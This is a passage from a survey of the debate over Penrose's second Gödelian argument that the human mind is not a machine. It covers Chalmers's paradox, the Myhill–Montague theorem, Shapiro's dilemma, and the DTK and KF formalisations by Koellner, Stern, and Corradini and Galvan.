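Penrose answered that Chalmers had made the second argument weaker than it was. Chalmers pointed out that, because step 2 of his version begins "Given that I know that I am F", it strictly shows only that nobody can *know* that they are F, which a mechanist can accept. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* describes results by the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson that make precise the difference between being F and knowing it. On certain natural assumptions about knowledge, idealised mathematicians cannot know that they are any particular machine. But those assumptions are consistent with their being a machine, and even with their knowing that they are one without knowing which.

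In Penrose's own wording, someone shows the mathematician F, and she reasons that if she were F, then F and F′ would both be sound, and G(F′) would be true but not provable in F′. She has now established that "if I am F, then G(F′) is true" without claiming to know whether she is F. Penrose said that F′ is supposed to capture exactly this kind of perception but cannot prove G(F′), so she cannot be F.

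Penrose states the last step only briefly, but Stern spells it out in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*. If the reasoner is F, then F proves everything she can establish, including the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′)". F′ is F with "I am F" added, so it can combine the two and prove G(F′). By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′), so she is not F. This argument would rule out any formal system anyone could show her, even if nobody ever confirmed that it was the right one.

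Penrose is right that this argument is stronger than the one Chalmers stated. But it doesn't answer the paradox, which doesn't use "I am F", either as something known or as a supposition. The mathematician still relies on her own soundness to infer "F is sound" from "I am F", so Penrose also had to show that she could rely on it without contradiction.

### A reasoner that can trust itself

Penrose thought mathematicians very probably could trust their own methods of proof, since the purpose of a proof is to "instil belief". He also objected to sentences such as McCullough's "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose", because they look too much like "This sentence is false". McCullough had expected this objection and pointed out that coding achieves the same result without explicit self-reference. Penrose's better reply was that Chalmers and McCullough had let their systems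 make assertions of every kind, so contradiction was to be expected, as it is for anyone who reasons freely about the set of all sets. He had avoided this in the book by letting his robots mark only Π1 sentences as unassailable.

To show that the restriction works, Penrose described an imaginary reasoner that asserts a Π1 sentence if and only if the sentence is true. No program could do this, so the reasoner is an oracle in Turing's sense, a device that has the right answers to questions no computer can settle. In private it may think about anything, including the fact that all its assertions are true. Penrose saw "nothing whatever" wrong with its believing in its own soundness.

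Chalmers's paradox does not work against the oracle. Its diagonal sentence G would be true exactly when the oracle does not assert G. Since the oracle asserts exactly the true Π1 sentences, G is true exactly when it is either not Π1 or false. If G were Π1, it would be true exactly when it was false, which is impossible. So G is not Π1, and the oracle never asserts it. G is therefore true, and the oracle can know this privately without contradiction.

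If a formal system F that also asserts only Π1 sentences replaces the oracle, "F does not assert G" means that a search never halts. The diagonal sentence is then a Π1 sentence, the ordinary Gödel sentence G(F), so a reasoner who is F cannot dismiss it as the wrong kind of statement. If she is certain that everything she asserts is true, she should assert G(F), but asserting it makes it false.

The reply therefore has some force against Chalmers's conclusion. His proof doesn't mention computability, but once the reasoner is limited to Π1 sentences, computability determines whether she has to judge the diagonal sentence. The same certainty leads a computer into contradiction but is harmless for the oracle, and Penrose's second argument needs such a difference.

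However, the oracle avoids trouble the same way as McCullough's subject with the buttons, who knew the answer but could not give it. The probes were meant to remove the gap between what the subject believes and what he can express, and Penrose restores that gap by counting only Π1 sentences as assertions. This restriction is reasonable if the question is which theorems mathematicians can prove, but it doesn't show that someone could be equally certain of *all* her beliefs.

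The restriction also leaves much of McCullough's dilemma unresolved. Penrose noted that one could repeat the argument with Π2 sentences, such as the statement that a program halts on every input. The diagonal sentence is again outside the class for a reasoner that asserts all and only the true Π2 sentences, but it is inside the class for a computer that can consult Penrose's oracle. If the second argument refutes the view that the mind is a computer, the same reasoning with Π2 sentences should refute the view that it is a computer with an oracle, and so on for stronger oracles. Penrose had said in the book that such arguments apply to much more than computers. He did not explain where they would stop applying, or what kind of physics could then describe the mind.

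The oracle example shows that a reasoner can believe in its own soundness for Π1 sentences without contradiction. But the oracle never has to use that belief to prove anything, whereas Penrose's mathematician has to combine it with "I am F" to derive the truth of G(F′). "I am F" is not a Π1 sentence, because it concerns what people can prove, not whether a computation halts. Penrose still had to show that the mathematician could infer the soundness of F′ from the soundness of F when "sound" means sound only for Π1 sentences. Stern argues that this inference is invalid.

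## Can the second argument be stated without contradiction?

Logicians commonly agree that Penrose's second argument is inconclusive, but the Swedish logician Per Lindström, in *Remarks on Penrose's "New Argument"* (2006), thought it was perhaps less clear exactly why. Lindström had already discussed the argument in a 2001 paper, and the philosopher Stewart Shapiro reconstructed it step by step in 2003. Stern gives a very similar reconstruction in symbols, which lets readers see what the argument assumes about human proof.

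### The argument in symbols

Let K(φ) mean that the sentence φ is absolutely provable, that is, an idealised human mathematician could prove it by some means. Let F(φ) mean that F proves φ. "I am F" then means that K and F hold of exactly the same sentences. It concerns only what the mathematician can prove, and her mind may work differently from a program that lists the theorems of F. Since F′ is F with "I am F" as an extra axiom, F′ proves φ exactly when F proves "if I am F, then φ".

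Penrose needs two principles about K:

- Soundness: if K(φ), then φ. Whatever is absolutely provable is true.
- Necessitation: anyone who has proved φ may conclude K(φ).

Write H for the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′)". The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that I am F. Everything F proves is then absolutely provable, and by soundness it is true.
2. If F′ proves φ, then F proves "if I am F, then φ". By step 1 that conditional is true, and I am F, so φ is true. F′ therefore also proves only truths.
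3. G(F′) is equivalent to the statement that F′ does not prove it. If F′ did prove it, it would be false, which step 2 rules out. So F′ does not prove G(F′), and G(F′) is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 derive G(F′) from "I am F", so they prove H. By necessitation, K(H).
5. If I am F, then F proves H, and so F′ proves G(F′). But step 3 showed that it does not. So I am not F.

Each step follows from the two principles, and F could have been any formal system.

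### The theorem of Myhill and Montague

John Myhill in 1960 and Richard Montague in 1963 showed that the two principles contradict each other if they apply to every sentence. The coding that Chalmers used for his paradox also produces a sentence γ for which one can prove γ ↔ ¬K(γ).

1. If K(γ), then γ by soundness, and hence ¬K(γ). So ¬K(γ).
2. By the equivalence, γ.
3. By necessitation, K(γ), which contradicts line 1.

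The proof needs only Robinson arithmetic, which is Peano arithmetic without induction. As in Chalmers's paradox, "I am F" does not appear in the proof. Contradictory premises imply every statement, so they would imply "I am F" as well as "I am not F".

This proof is shorter than Chalmers's because it assumes soundness, meaning that everything absolutely provable is *true*, and not just that the reasoner is certain of being consistent. It therefore doesn't need Chalmers's other assumptions about what the reasoner knows of its own beliefs. People who admit that some of their firmest convictions may be false can reject soundness and so avoid Myhill's and Montague's arguments, but they still face Chalmers's paradox if they are certain that their convictions are consistent. Penrose cannot reject soundness, because step 1 depends on it.

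Gödel had expected this kind of trouble. According to Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), he was convinced that the mind is not a machine but did not believe he could establish it. He told the logician Hao Wang that if someone cleared up the "intensional paradoxes", which concern notions such as proof and belief, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine". If Gödel was right, there should be consistent principles about K that still rule out every F.

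### Shapiro's dilemma

Shapiro argued that Penrose has no good way to find such principles. If the notions of truth and absolute provability apply to every sentence, the premises are inconsistent. The usual ways of restricting these notions either invalidate a step of the argument or rest on assumptions that a mechanist can reject.

The simplest restriction is to apply soundness and necessitation only to sentences of arithmetic. This excludes γ, which mentions K. But H also mentions K, because "I am F" does. As Stern points out, the restriction therefore also blocks two steps of the argument. Step 2 needs soundness for conditionals that begin "if I am F", and step 4 needs necessitation for H.

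Another standard remedy divides K into levels. K₀ covers proofs of arithmetical sentences, K₁ covers proofs of sentences that mention K₀, and so on. If F matches K₀, the new version of H mentions K₀, so a proof of it belongs only to K₁, and nothing follows about whether F proves H. If F matches K₁ instead, the corresponding conditional moves up to K₂. Stern credits Shapiro with observing that the same problem returns at every level.

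A third possibility is to exclude only the paradoxical sentences, but logicians have found it hard to say which those are. Penrose would also need a classification that a computer could at least list, because the argument supposes that F can reproduce the mathematician's reasoning. The best proposals in the literature are far too complex for a computer to list.

Stern considers one more repair, which gives up necessitation. The mathematician has just derived H, but even if she is F, she can conclude that F proves H only if she knows that F is the system she is reasoning in. The repaired argument is consistent, but it shows only that nobody can both be F and know it, which is weaker than the conclusion Penrose wanted.

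### Penrose's restriction to Π1 sentences

In his reply to Chalmers, Penrose (1996) proposed his own restriction, which was to read "sound" as "sound for Π1 sentences". This excludes γ, but step 2 no longer works. Suppose F is sound for Π1 sentences and F′ proves a Π1 sentence P. Then F proves "if I am F, then P". That conditional is not a Π1 sentence, so F's soundness for Π1 sentences does not guarantee that it is true.

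Even if "I am F" is true and F is sound for Π1 sentences, adding "I am F" to F might produce a system that is not. Feferman's system (Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent) is sound for Π1 sentences, but adding a certain true sentence to it makes it unsound for them.

Penrose said that he had already kept to the restriction in Section 3.16 of *Shadows of the Mind*, which contains the full version of the argument. There he writes M for the mechanisms that produced the robots and builds two formal systems, Q(M) and Q_M(M), from the robots' starred Π1 sentences. The second, which corresponds to F′, collects the Π1 sentences that the robots assert on the hypothesis that M produced them.

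Both systems therefore contain only Π1 sentences, as Penrose said. But a sentence P enters Q_M(M) because some robot has worked out that *if* M produced the robots, then P. To trust Q_M(M), the robots must trust such conditionals, which are not Π1 sentences. The restriction stops the robots from putting stars on these conditionals, but the argument still depends on them.

Penrose could openly allow for this by applying soundness and necessitation both to Π1 sentences and to conditionals of the form "if I am F, then P", where P is a Π1 sentence. Let "I am F" mean that F and the mathematician agree on all sentences of these two kinds. The five steps then work, because H is one of these conditionals.

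These narrower premises are also consistent. The oracle in Penrose's reply, which asserts exactly the true Π1 sentences, satisfies them if it also asserts all the permitted conditionals. No formal system proves all the true Π1 sentences and no false ones, so "I am F" is false of the oracle for every F, and every conditional that begins with it is true. Stern concluded that the second argument is "simply incoherent", which is right if the two principles apply without restriction but too harsh for this version.

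The narrower version has a different fault. G(F′) is equivalent to the statement that F does not prove H, so H is equivalent to "if I am F, then F does not prove H". If a mathematician is not F, H is harmless because its "if" clause is false. If she is F, H amounts to the statement that she cannot prove H. As with γ, if her proofs are sound, H is true and she cannot prove it.

A mechanist can therefore accept that steps 1 to 3 lead from soundness to H but deny that they are a proof the mathematician could give. The steps use her own soundness as a premise, and she may be sound without being able to prove it. Whether she may apply necessitation to H depends on whether she is F, which the argument was supposed to decide. So the narrower version avoids the contradiction only by running into the other half of Shapiro's dilemma.

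Stern reports that Koellner found a similar circularity in Lucas's argument. Anyone who could tell whether any given system is consistent could settle every Π1 sentence by adding the sentence to Robinson arithmetic and checking whether the result is consistent. No machine can do that, so anyone who credits people with this ability has already assumed that they are not machines.

### Making truth explicit

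Stern and the philosopher Peter Koellner independently tried another approach. They suspected that the paradoxes about proof come from paradoxes about truth, in which case a consistent theory of truth should remove both. They therefore gave truth its own predicate, Tr, and restated soundness as K(φ) → Tr(φ), which means that whatever is absolutely provable is true.

Stern rewrote the second argument in this form and found that it needs three assumptions about truth. The first is that one may infer Tr(φ) from φ. The second is that if a conditional and its antecedent are true, so is its consequent. The third is that Tr gives the right answers for sentences of arithmetic. The Liar sentence λ, which is equivalent to ¬Tr(λ), makes these assumptions inconsistent.

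1. If λ holds, the first assumption gives Tr(λ), but λ is equivalent to ¬Tr(λ). So ¬λ.
2. By the first assumption again, Tr(¬λ). And since ¬λ is equivalent to Tr(λ), also Tr(λ).
3. Since λ and ¬λ are both true, the second assumption makes everything that follows from them true, including 0 = 1. This contradicts the third assumption.

Restricting the first assumption, soundness and necessitation to sentences that do not contain Tr does not prevent a contradiction. Stern derives one from the sentence γ, which contains K but not Tr. Without the second assumption, the remaining principles are consistent but too weak to refute mechanism. Stern proves this by constructing models in which K holds of exactly the sentences that some Turing machine lists.

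### Koellner's system DTK

In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner used a more careful theory of truth called DT, which Feferman published in 2008. Its predicate D applies to determinate sentences, which are definitely true or false. All sentences of arithmetic are determinate, but the Liar is not. One may always infer φ from Tr(φ), but one may infer Tr(φ) from φ only if φ is determinate. Koellner added K to DT and called the result DTK. Necessitation has the same limit in DTK, so a proof of φ gives K(φ) only if one can also prove that φ is determinate.

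The second argument is invalid in DTK. Koellner traced the failure to two steps, because each uses an indeterminate sentence. One infers the truth of "I am F", which step 2 needs when F′ takes that sentence as an axiom. The other applies necessitation to H.

Koellner also proved that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of DTK, but neither half of it can be proved or refuted there. DTK therefore leaves open whether some machine matches human mathematicians and whether some truths are beyond human proof. The results of Reinhardt and Carlson hold in a simpler system called EAT, which cannot express paradoxical sentences. Koellner's first paper uses these results against the older arguments of Lucas and Penrose. The second argument needs a richer system because it applies K to sentences that contain K.

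The result depends on the principles chosen, and someone might find better ones. Koellner showed that it still holds when he strengthens the principles for K, and he gave reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help. But he acknowledged, in a passage Stern quotes, that it is hard to see how anyone could prove this for every possible theory. Almost all of the work also assumes classical logic, and giving up classical logic is a common response to the paradoxes.

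### A repair by Corradini and Galvan

In *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022), Corradini and Galvan argued that the two steps Koellner found faulty in Penrose's argument can be repaired. In DTK, "I am F" is indeterminate if it means that F and K agree on every sentence of the system's language, but determinate if it means only that they agree on the sentences of arithmetic. Corradini and Galvan said that both steps are legitimate on the arithmetical reading.

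The conclusion is then weaker. If some F proves exactly the arithmetical sentences that people can prove, then people know at least one true sentence outside arithmetic that F cannot derive. But Penrose's claim was about Π1 sentences, which belong to arithmetic. This result is compatible with a machine that lists every Π1 sentence people can prove, and mechanism about mathematics could still be true.

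In *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (2024), Corradini and Galvan emphasised that a difference between mind and machine need not favour the mind, since a machine might prove arithmetical sentences that people cannot. They also derived in DTK that no F agrees with K on every sentence of the language. However, this statement is indeterminate, so DTK does not allow one to conclude that it is true or known.

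They added that if a machine surpassed people in arithmetic, people could not know that it was consistent. Their proof assumes that a consistent system is sound for all sentences of arithmetic, which is false. Feferman's system is again a counterexample. Anyone who knows that Peano arithmetic is consistent can also know that Feferman's system is consistent, yet that system proves a false arithmetical sentence, which no sound mathematician could prove. The claim does hold for Π1 sentences, however. If people knew that a machine was consistent, they could prove any Π1 sentence it proved by pointing to the machine's proof.

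### Stern's refutation of mechanism

In *Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine?* (2018), Stern showed that mechanism *is* refutable in KF, a theory of truth named after Saul Kripke and Feferman. One of KF's defenders is Tim Maudlin, who had reviewed Penrose in *Psyche*. Some sentences in KF, including the Liar, are neither true nor false. Stern's proof needs only two facts about truth in KF: a true "either-or" sentence has at least one true part, and φ follows from Tr(φ). The proof also assumes that everything absolutely provable is true and that any system proposed as a model of the mind uses classical logic.

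1. Suppose that some such system proves exactly the absolutely provable sentences. Then everything it proves is true.
2. Classical logic proves "λ or ¬λ", whatever λ may be. The system therefore proves it, and so it is true.
3. Then either λ is true or ¬λ is true. If λ is true, ¬λ follows, because λ is equivalent to ¬Tr(λ). If ¬λ is true, ¬λ follows directly. So ¬λ.
4. But ¬λ is equivalent to Tr(λ), and λ follows from that. This is a contradiction, so no such system exists.

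The proof includes no claim about which system the mind might be, so it avoids the difficulty about knowing that one is F. It also uses the Liar instead of a Gödel sentence.

Stern did not find the result convincing. KF proves "λ or ¬λ" by ordinary logic and also proves that this sentence is not true. Both sides of the debate assume that what a good mathematical theory proves is true, and Stern's argument works only because KF violates that assumption. KF also cannot prove that anti-mechanism is *true*. Under Maudlin's rules for using the theory, one may assert that the mind is not a machine, but not that this assertion is true.

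Another reason to doubt that the proof helps Penrose is that "λ or ¬λ" is not true in KF, so by soundness it is not absolutely provable either. The idealised mathematician therefore differs from every classical machine in being unable to prove a law of logic that the machine proves. This is the opposite of what Penrose wanted to show, which was that people can prove more than any machine. The refutation would also not apply to a program that used a weaker logic and never asserted "λ or ¬λ".
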